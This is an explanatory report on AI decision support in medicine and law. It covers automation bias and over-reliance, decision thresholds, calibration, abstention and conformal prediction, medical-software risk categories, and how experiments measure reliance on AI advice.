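# The Risks of AI Explanations and Decision Support in Medicine and Law

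## What AI decision support is and how it can cause harm

Decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally makes. Doctors have used simple kinds for decades, such as electrocardiograph machines that print a suggested heart-rhythm diagnosis and prescribing systems that warn of dangerous drug combinations. Newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples, to estimate a patient's risk and read medical images. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, now also summarize research, draft letters and answer legal questions. A doctor, lawyer or judge still signs the order, brief or judgment and is responsible for it.

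Doctors and lawyers now commonly use AI. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians who answered an annual survey used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives a 2026 figure of 72%, so the exact level is somewhat uncertain. Much of this use does not directly involve diagnosis. In the survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, while only 17% used it to assist diagnosis, according to O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026). Among Texas lawyers, use rose from 30% in 2024 to 62%, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026). Legal research was the most common purpose, and twice as many users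 chose ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, as the most popular specialist legal product.

### Outputs and explanations

A laboratory analyser reports a potassium level, which the doctor then interprets. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that AI systems supply the interpretation too. That interpretation enters the doctor's deliberation directly.

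AI decision support comes in several forms, which go wrong in different ways. A risk score is a number, such as a 2% chance that a lesion is malignant. A single case cannot refute it, because two in every hundred patients with that score should turn out to have cancer. A ranked list puts candidate diagnoses or relevant judgments in order, and may leave out the right one. An alert interrupts a task, and a doctor may take the absence of one to mean that all is well. Drafted text, such as a discharge note or a legal argument, can be sound except for one line. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists partly correct output among the things that make reliance on LLMs hard to measure. A cited answer adds sources to the text, but a source may not exist or may not support the sentence that cites it.

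An explanation is anything shown with an output to give the reason for it. For a medical image, this is often a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the result. For a risk score, it may be a list of the patient's features that raised or lowered the score, or a few similar past cases with known outcomes. LLMs can generate written reasons. Citations are also explanations, and they have the practical advantage that a reader can look up the source without knowing how the system works. Later sections discuss whether an explanation reports what really produced the output and whether it helps the person who reads it.

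Software can inform, recommend or act. For example, "2% risk of malignancy" is information, while "biopsy not indicated" is a recommendation. Software acts when its result takes effect without a professional judging the case, and it is then no longer decision support. Sánchez describes one such system, which screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In a trial with 900 participants, no specialist re-read the images at the point of care. The system detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

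In practice, the boundaries between providing information, making a recommendation and acting are unclear. If a clinic's policy is to biopsy every lesion scored above 5%, the score alone amounts to a recommendation. If a doctor has forty recommendations to sign before lunch, the software is close to acting on its own. Whether a system presents its output as information or as a recommendation may still matter. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of 74 studies, lists this choice among the design features that affect how far people over-rely on a system. Regulators make similar distinctions in law.

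### What makes a decision high-stakes

A wrong recommendation can do more harm in medicine or law than in choosing a film, because the loss can be severe and irreversible. An untreated cancer can spread, and a client can lose a claim that no court will reopen. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Decision support could reduce that number or increase it, depending on its quality.

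The loss also falls largely on someone other than the user. A doctor who accepts an AI's answer without checking it saves time, but if the AI has missed a tumour, the patient suffers. Harm can also reach people who never chose to involve a computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, mentions harm to bystanders ranging from false legal accusations to death. Users could have less motive to check the AI when others bear most of the loss. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI answer against what they gain by being right. When the researchers paid participants in a maze-solving task more for correct answers, the participants accepted fewer wrong ones. Solving mazes is very different from clinical work, and doctors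 and lawyers bear part of the loss through professional discipline and liability, but they still have less incentive to check than if they bore all of it.

Errors in these fields often surface late. A physician who wrongly leaves a lesion alone on an AI system's advice may not discover the mistake for months, or may never discover it if the patient moves to another practice. Meanwhile, the damage grows, and the physician cannot learn that the system is weak on lesions of that kind.

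### Two cases, and three links from output to harm

A physician might use an AI system when examining a patient with a suspicious lesion. The system labels the lesion "low risk", estimates the risk at 2%, highlights the parts of the image that influenced the result, and lists the features of the patient's history that lowered the estimate. The physician must then decide whether to take a biopsy, a tissue sample that would settle the diagnosis but requires a small procedure.

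A lawyer might have a brief due the next day and four precedents supplied by an AI system, each with a name, a citation, a summary and a sentence on why it applies. The lawyer must then decide whether to file the brief as it stands.

In either case, an AI error causes harm only if the person accepts the wrong output and doing so has serious consequences. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this could happen with the lesion. A usually reliable system is given an image unlike those in its training data and still returns a low risk of malignancy. The busy clinician stops considering alternatives, and the patient goes home with an untreated cancer. The legal error has already happened: Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who unknowingly submitted a brief with six non-existent cases that an LLM had generated.

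Harm follows only if the system errs, a person accepts the error, and the accepted error does damage. The physician may biopsy the lesion anyway. The lawyer may search for the four cases in a legal database and find only three. The false precedent may support a point that nobody disputes, in which case the main consequence is the court's displeasure. Expected harm is therefore the product of how often the system errs, how often people accept its errors, and how much damage those errors do. A system that is rarely wrong can still be dangerous if people nearly always accept its errors and the damage is severe.

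In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) studied electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) from primary care in one Swedish region. They collected every ECG from the first half of 2016 on which the machine's software had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter. Both rhythm disorders raise the risk of stroke, and doctors commonly treat them with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. Specialists then re-read the 988 traces.

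The software was wrong on 89 of them, or 9%. Of its fibrillation diagnoses, 7% were false, compared with 34% of its flutter diagnoses. The primary care physician's own reading was available for 77 of the 89 errors, and in 36 of those, or 47%, the physician had accepted the software's diagnosis. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though none had a major bleed on record. In nine cases the physician had asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

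The software is old and the numbers are small, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The decline at each step is more instructive. Physicians accepted 36 of the software's 89 errors, and 12 of those led to needless treatment. The errors had consequences even though no patients bled. Physicians sent ten patients to the emergency department, and Lindow and colleagues warn that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and shape later care. The study included only traces on which the software had reported a disorder, so it could not count patients whose disorder the software had missed.

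### The parts of a decision

To judge whether the physician or the lawyer decided well, we need to specify what the decision consisted of. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) takes its definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory. A decision problem has a state of the world that is uncertain at the time of choosing, a set of possible actions, a rule that scores each action in each state (its utility), and information about which state is true.

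| Element | The biopsy | The brief |
|---|---|---|
| States | The lesion is malignant or benign | A cited case exists and supports the point, or it does not |
| Actions | Take a sample, or leave the lesion alone | File as it stands, check first, or drop the case |
| Utilities | A missed cancer is very costly, a needless biopsy mildly so | A false precedent risks sanctions and the client's claim; checking costs time |
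| Information | The examination, the history, the AI estimate and its track record | The AI answer, its citations, and what the lawyer knows of the law and of the system |

The track record matters because a physician can learn little from an output without knowing how the system's outputs correspond to patients' true conditions. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 past lesions like this one were malignant, so the physician would put the risk at 10% before seeing the output. The system labelled 800 of the 1,000 low-risk, and 16 of those 800 proved malignant. Given the label, the risk is 16 in 800, or 2%.

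The best action is the one with the highest expected utility, or equivalently the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the losses in each possible state multiplied by their probabilities. Suppose a lesion has a 0.02 probability of being cancer, and a missed cancer has a loss of 100 while a needless biopsy has a loss of 1. Leaving the lesion alone has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, and a biopsy has an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The physician should therefore biopsy, even though the system has labelled the lesion low-risk and the label is informative. If a missed cancer had a loss of only 40, leaving the lesion alone would have an expected loss of 0.8 and would be the better choice. Because the best action depends on the losses as well as the probabilities, any system that recommends an action has some weighting of losses built into it, whether or not the physician has been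 told what it is.

Hullman and colleagues argue that a decision should be judged by the information available at the time, not by how things turned out. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast predicts heavy rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Similarly, a physician who sees a missed cancer as 40 times as bad, leaves the lesion alone and later learns that it was malignant has made a defensible decision with a bad outcome. All three links to harm held, but nobody over-relied on the AI. Experiments on AI advice often blur this distinction. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flawed human decisions, and only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best answer.

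This defence is weaker for the lawyer, who can usually check in minutes whether a case exists, whereas the physician cannot see the true state of the lesion without cutting into it. Checking that the case supports the point requires close reading and takes longer, so in that respect the lawyer's position is more like the physician's.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Concern that people follow machines too readily began with aircraft and ships. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Psychologists who worked with NASA in the 1990s named this pattern automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, a study using airline-style cockpit simulators, defines it as the errors people make when they rely on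 automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information themselves. These are either omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation gave no warning, or commission errors, in which a person follows an automated instruction without checking it or despite available evidence that contradicts it.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which a computerised aid improved average performance but introduced a new kind of mistake that the average concealed. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to 100 events, and half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students who had it knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. They still missed an average of 2.44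 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without the aid, and obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students without the aid.

Medical researchers took up the idea of automation bias as clinical software spread. Goddard and colleagues reviewed the scattered research for a health audience in 2011. They also found that decision support improved overall performance but introduced new errors, which researchers often failed to recognise. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that most of the evidence still came from aviation and process control, with a handful of studies on mammograms, ECGs and clinical questions. In prescribing, a doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a harmful prescription because no alert appeared, and a commission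 error by withholding a safe drug because of a false alert.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or doing what it advises. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. People who rely too much on a machine therefore do not necessarily trust it too much.

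People's stated trust in a decision aid can differ widely from how much they rely on it. The students in Skitka's study estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was really 94%, yet they followed roughly two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Professionals have behaved similarly. In a simulator study described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

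In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in, as a junior doctor might when the hospital's workflow runs through it. More than three-quarters of physicians tell the AMA that AI improves their ability to care for patients, but this measures their attitude toward AI. Measuring how often they would accept a wrong risk estimate requires observing what they do when they get one.

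## When an AI output warrants caution

Physicians and lawyers cannot check every AI output with equal care, so they need a way to decide which ones deserve caution. One way is to estimate the expected harm per output, p × q × L, where p is the error rate (the chance that an output is wrong), q is the acceptance rate (the chance that a person acts on a wrong output), and L is the loss when that happens. This formula and the rule for checking that follows from it are illustrations, not a published standard.

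### Accepted errors and prevented errors

Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of its outputs and its users accept 40% of those errors. Over 1,000 outputs, it makes 50 errors and users accept 20 of them. A better system is wrong on only 2%, but its users have come to trust it and accept 90% of its errors, or 18 out of 20. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of accepted errors has hardly changed. Developers can estimate the error rate by testing the software alone, but measuring how often users accept errors requires observing what they do when the advice is wrong.

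Counting only accepted errors leaves out the mistakes that AI helps people correct. Suppose a physician working alone would get 60 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the AI is right on all 60, and the physician accepts right advice as readily as wrong advice. With the 5% system, the physician corrects 24 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, leaving 56 errors. With the 2% system, the physician corrects 54 and makes 18 new ones, leaving 24. The more trusted system is much safer overall, although it leads to almost as many accepted errors.

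Both pairings still do worse than the software alone, which would have made 50 errors in one case and 20 in the other. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) say a pairing achieves complementary performance only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They also argue that wrongly following the AI matters less when the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right.

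An error count also leaves out how serious each error is, so each kind of error needs its own L. If the 54 corrected mistakes were needless biopsies with a loss of 1 each, and the 18 new ones were missed cancers with a loss of 100 each, the 2% system would prevent a loss of 54 and cause a loss of 1,800.

### When a check is worth its cost

A user who would otherwise accept an output can check it first. Let d be the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, and let c be the burden of checking, in the same units as L. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. The check reduces this loss by p × d × L, so it is worth doing when that reduction is greater than c.

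If p = 0.02, L = 500 and c = 5, the expected loss without a check is 10. A check that catches 60% of errors reduces this loss by 6, which is more than c. A check that catches 30% reduces it by only 3, which is less than c. The output is equally dangerous in both cases, so the lack of a good check doesn't justify less caution. The user can look for a better check, choose the safer action or leave the AI's answer out of the decision.

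A physician's second look at an image may be a weak check if the physician already knows that the system labelled the lesion low-risk. A colleague who has not seen the label might catch more. In the Swedish ECG study, asking a cardiologist was a very effective check.

The lawyer can quickly look up whether a case exists, and doing so catches nearly every invented one. If d is 1, and L and c remain 500 and 5, the search is worthwhile when more than 1% of such citations are false. Reading the judgment to see whether it supports the point takes longer. If c rises to 60 and reading catches 90% of misleading summaries, it is worthwhile only when more than about 13% of summaries are misleading. But if L is 5,000 because the client's whole claim rests on that precedent, the break-even rate falls to 1.3%. With these numbers, the lawyer should look up all four cases and read most closely the one the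 argument depends on.

The rule is a simplification. Checking can lead a user to reject a correct answer, so c should include the expected loss from doing so. Checking can also be worth more than the rule implies, because catching an error may make the user more careful with similar outputs later.

### Thresholds for treatment and proof

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the formula. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H is the net harm of treating one who does not, and P is the probability of disease. Treatment then has an expected benefit of P × B and an expected harm of (1 − P) × H. The two are equal when P is at the treatment threshold, 1 / (1 + B/H), above which the physician should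 treat.

The same arithmetic applies to the biopsy. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 40 times as bad, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%. The lesion's 2% risk lies between the two thresholds.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended the method to cases where a further test is available. They derived a lower threshold, below which the physician should withhold treatment, and an upper threshold, above which the physician should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

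Like a test, an AI output can be informative and still have no value for a decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of a signal as the gain in expected utility for an ideal decision-maker who has it, compared with one who knows only the prior probabilities. In the earlier invented series of 1,000 lesions, the threshold for biopsy is a 1% risk. Without the AI, a physician would put each lesion's risk at 10% and biopsy them all. The 800 lesions labelled low-risk have a 2% risk, so the physician should still biopsy them, and the label has no value.

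Following the label could even do harm. If this physician skipped the biopsy for all 800 low-risk lesions, 784 patients would avoid a needless biopsy, but the 16 missed cancers would do as much harm as 1,600 needless biopsies. The physician would have been wrong to act on the words "low risk" even though the 2% figure was exactly right. With the 2.4% threshold, the missed cancers would do only as much harm as 640 needless biopsies, so following the label would bring a net benefit equal to avoiding 144 of them.

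A threshold must also match what the system predicts. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with a repeat blood clot. The formula then counts the outcome twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. They propose treating when the risk of the outcome exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of outcomes that treatment prevents. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of repeat clots, the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who considers the drug's harm as bad as a clot, and 5% for one who considers it twice as bad. An AI estimate of 4% would then favour treatment for the first patient but not the second.

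Courts face a similar choice between two errors. If convicting an innocent defendant is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, conviction has the lower expected loss only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, as one might assume in a civil dispute over money, the threshold is 0.5. Courts usually express these standards in words, and the 0.91 figure depends on the assumed ratio, but the difference between the thresholds shows that an AI output strong enough for a civil claim may be far too weak for a conviction. The threshold for conviction applies to the probability of guilt given all the evidence, which a 95% match from a face-recognition system does not provide.

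### Calibration and the single case

A threshold is of little use unless the probability compared with it is trustworthy. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 2% of the lesions it scores at 2% should be malignant. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, write perfect calibration as P(Y = 1 | f = b) = b, where Y = 1 means the condition is present, f is the system's score and b is any value the score can take.

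Average accuracy is a much cruder guide to when an output warrants caution. The Swedish ECG software's error rate was far higher for flutter than overall, so a physician who relied on the average would have trusted its flutter diagnoses too much.

A calibrated score still reflects an average, though only over cases with the same score. A score of 2% can be correct for 1,000 patients as a group while 750 of them have a risk of 1% and 250 have a risk of 5%. A calibrated score can also be useless. If 10% of lesions are malignant, a system that scores every lesion at 10% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

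Users' own opinions of a case can also complicate their use of AI confidence scores. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational user who would treat a patient at one level of personal and AI confidence would also treat when both are higher. They prove that, for some populations of cases, no user who follows this pattern can make the best decisions, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

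An invented example with 400 patients shows how this can happen. The system scores half of them at 40% and half at 60%, and each score is correct on average.

| | AI score 40% | AI score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Physician doubts disease | 40 of 150 ill (27%) | 75 of 100 ill (75%) |
| Physician suspects disease | 40 of 50 ill (80%) | 45 of 100 ill (45%) |
| All patients | 80 of 200 ill (40%) | 120 of 200 ill (60%) |

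Suppose treatment is right when the risk is above 50%. The physician should then treat suspected patients with a score of 40%, but not suspected patients with a score of 60%. That would seem absurd to anyone who expects a higher score to mean a higher risk. It could happen if a harmless feature raises both the physician's suspicion and the AI's score, making their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The best rule consistent with that expectation treats everyone except the doubted patients with a score of 40%, and gets 130 of the 400 decisions wrong. The best possible rule gets 120 wrong.

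The proposed remedy is alignment, which requires that the true risk not fall when the person's confidence and the AI's confidence both rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four tasks involving paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and people's incomes. AI advice improved people's predictions in every task, but people with advice outperformed the AI alone only in the city task, where alignment was best. The tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution about this result.

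Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested alignment directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, then saw an AI estimate and could change their guess. In the main comparison, the AI was perfectly calibrated for every group, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Alignment therefore seems to matter, but when the researchers tried to improve it by adjusting the scores of a poorly aligned AI, the gain was only about 2 points.

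Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) showed in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that, with perfect alignment, the best rule for a user to learn is a cut-off on the AI's score that depends on the user's own confidence. The cut-off is the score at which the risk, given both the user's and the AI's confidence, reaches the treatment threshold. Without alignment, the user may have to learn the right action separately for each combination of personal and AI confidence, which takes far more cases. The analysis assumes that the user finds out the truth after every decision. Doctors do when they start an antibiotic and the laboratory result arrives later, but they may never find out if they leave a lesion alone.

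### Systems that abstain or hand over a case

Software can also withhold an answer when it is too uncertain. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c. If the most likely answer has probability m, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − m, so the system should answer only when m is above 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

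Chow's rule in this form treats all errors as equally bad. A system that is 98% sure a lesion is benign would pass the 80% test, but a physician with a 1% treatment threshold should biopsy that lesion because there is still a 2% chance it is not benign. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed using different thresholds for different answers.

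An unfamiliar case is harder to detect than an ambiguous one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two reasons to abstain. A case can be ambiguous because similar past cases had different answers, or novel because the training data contained few or no similar cases. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. If a classifier gives a 98% probability of "benign" for a type of lesion that was absent from its training data, the rule accepts the answer because the probability is high. To detect novelty, developers need a separate measure of how far a case lies from the training data. A user should also treat an unusual patient or a new area of law as a warning, however high the stated probability.

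When a system abstains, a person has to decide instead, and that person may do no better. Computer scientists therefore also train systems to choose between the AI and a person for each case, an approach called learning to defer. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being right on a scan and the available physicians have a 60% chance. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the AI would abstain. A system that has learned to defer would decide the case itself, because a physician would probably do worse. It might still refer a scan that the AI is 95% likely to get right, if specialists get 99% of such scans right. Training such a system requires data on people's decisions as well as the true answers.

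Corvelo Benz and colleagues stress that this arrangement differs from one in which a person makes every decision with AI advice. When the system decides a case itself, it is no longer decision support.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The developer runs a classifier on cases with known diagnoses that were not in its training data, and records how poorly each true diagnosis fits the classifier's output. The developer then sets a cut-off that includes, say, 90% of those true diagnoses. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that falls within the cut-off. If new patients come from the same population as the test cases, the list will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the classifier's probabilities are poor. A list with several diagnoses works as a partial abstention, which *Classification with Reject Option*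 (2025) describes as closely connected to conformal prediction.

The 90% is again an average over patients. If 10% of lesions are malignant, a system could list only "benign" for every patient, include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time and miss every cancer. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, if they have enough malignant cases. The guarantee does not cover patients from a population unlike the one in the test data.

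### Risk categories for medical software

Regulators tend to use categories because they need to classify a product before anyone has measured how users respond to it. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, describes risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability of harm depends on both p and q, since a wrong output usually causes no harm unless someone acts on it.

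The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a more specific scheme for software. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts products into four categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact), based on the patient's condition and how significant the software's information is to the decision.

| What the software's information does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
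|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. A condition is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important to prevent irreversible consequences, but a delay of hours would not normally affect whether the patient lives. A condition is non-serious if an accurate diagnosis is important but not vital. Information drives management if it is used to guide the next test or treatment, and informs management if no immediate or near-term action will follow.

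Software for skin lesions can fall into two of the categories. It is in category IV if it identifies a lesion as malignant or benign, and in category III if it takes pictures or monitors growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses for the diagnosis. The category depends on the use the manufacturer describes, so it would not change even though a physician with no time to consider anything else could treat the supplementary information as a diagnosis.

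The grid therefore mainly measures L and the software's intended role in the decision. IMDRF lists users' dependence on the output and their ability to detect errors among the things that affect patient safety, but these affect the category only indirectly, through the definitions of the conditions. In a serious condition, for example, the user is supposed to have time to notice a wrong recommendation. So two products in the same category can have very different values of p and q.

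IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid. It notes that experts have no widely agreed way to calculate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the risk from other factors where possible. Applied to an AI output, this means the assessor assumes the output is wrong and asks whether anyone would act on it and how bad that would be. Its questions for manufacturers include whether the user has enough time to review the basis for an output and whether the software creates a single point of failure. The US exemption for some decision support raises similar questions about reviewing the basis of a recommendation.

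One of the document's examples is software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows a clinician only the patients whose estimated risk is above a threshold. IMDRF considers the software's risk fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care gives other chances to spot it. But if the software wrongly leaves a patient out, the clinician has no output to question, so q for that error is close to 1 unless another part of the patient's care reveals the problem.

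### Unknown error rates, shared errors and losses without a price

Users rarely know p for the case in front of them, but they can rearrange the rule to find the error rate above which a check is worthwhile, c / (d × L). With c = 5, d = 0.6 and L = 500, this break-even rate is about 1.7%. A physician who cannot confidently rule out a higher error rate on such cases should check, even without an exact figure for p. Setting p to 1, as IMDRF suggests, helps identify dangerous uses of software, but it would justify almost any check, so it cannot help a busy user decide which checks to make.

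The formulas also give wrong results if people estimate q or d from the wrong cases. Suppose a physician is right on 90% of all scans and the AI is wrong on 50 scans out of 1,000. If the physician's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the physician would misread only 5 of those 50. But the scans the AI misreads may be hard for everyone. If the physician misreads 60% of them, the physician will agree with 30 of the AI's errors. Anyone relying on the 90% figure would then greatly overestimate how well the physician can check the AI. Agreement between two AI systems may be weak evidence for the same reason if they learned from similar data, and a lawyer gains little by asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation. The most useful check is one that fails on different cases from the AI, such as a search of a legal database.

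Losses can be harder to estimate than probabilities. Suppose a judge uses a score for the risk of reoffending to decide whom to detain before trial, and detains everyone with a risk above 30%. The threshold formula implies that needlessly detaining one person is 3/7 as bad as releasing one who goes on to offend. Few judges would endorse such a ratio, but any fixed cut-off that a court uses to minimise expected loss implies one. If the court states the ratio, others can object to it.

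Some people would reject the calculation altogether because they see liberty as a right that a court may not trade away, however large the benefit to others. Adding up losses also ignores who bears them. In the earlier example, the 2% system reduced the physician's errors from 60 to 24, but 18 of the 24 fell on people whom the physician would have judged correctly without it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that maximising average utility may not be enough when decisions affect individuals, because the decision-maker may also care about fairness. A court that refuses to assign a value to liberty can still use part of the calculation. If two checks on a risk score cost the same and one catches twice as many errors, the court should prefer that one, whatever a day in detention is worth.

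## What over-reliance means and how to measure it

The acceptance rate q measures how often people act on wrong outputs, but not whether they had good reason to. A physician who follows a system that is right 98% of the time will sometimes act on a wrong output, and so will one who signs whatever appears on the screen. Over-reliance means following AI advice more than is warranted, and researchers disagree about what "warranted" requires. Most experiments count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. In a rival approach, researchers estimate how often a person should have followed the advice, given what they could see at the time. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same behaviour.

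### Automation bias, complacency, anchoring and deference

Automation bias could lead a physician to leave a malignant lesion alone because the software labelled it low-risk (a commission error), or to overlook a second lesion that the software did not mark (an omission error). A lawyer makes an omission error when an AI summary does not mention that a higher court has overruled a precedent and the lawyer therefore misses it.

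Omission errors are harder to count, because there is no output to accept or reject. Researchers need to know what people would have noticed unaided, so half the students in Skitka's flight simulation had no aid. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as errors of commission, and the standard measures count only those. They also note that people who over-rely rarely mean to hand over responsibility for a decision.

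Complacency is a lapse of attention. A physician who stops looking closely at images after two hundred correct labels is complacent even if every label that day is right, but the lapse causes an error only when a label is wrong. Raees and Papangelis treat both complacency and automation bias as causes of over-reliance.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later estimates close to the first number or answer one considers, whatever its source. A physician who would have estimated a lesion's risk at 10% might settle on 4% after seeing the AI's 2%, but a colleague's guess could have the same effect. People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also anchor on their own answer and give the advice less weight.

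Reasonable deference means following advice because there are good grounds to think it more likely to be right than one's own judgment, as when a primary care physician accepts a cardiologist's reading of an ECG. A single accepted recommendation doesn't show whether the physician deferred sensibly or never thought about it. The difference appears over many cases, because someone who defers for good reasons will follow the software less often where its record is poor, as it was for atrial flutter in the Swedish study.

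### The judge-advisor experiment

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Most use the judge-advisor system, a design from older research on human advice. The "judge" is whoever makes the decision, whether or not they are a court judge, and the advisor can be a person or a machine. The judge answers, sees the advice and answers again.

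*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation and, to show that they had read it, had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

If researchers do not record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice, they can count only how often the final answers match right and wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this count cannot separate people who changed their minds because of the advice from people who already agreed with it. They also see an ethical difference between a physician who would have found a cancer but missed it because of the software's advice and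 one who would have missed it anyway.

In a yes-or-no task, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how researchers classify them.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Classified without the first answer | Classified by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
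| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

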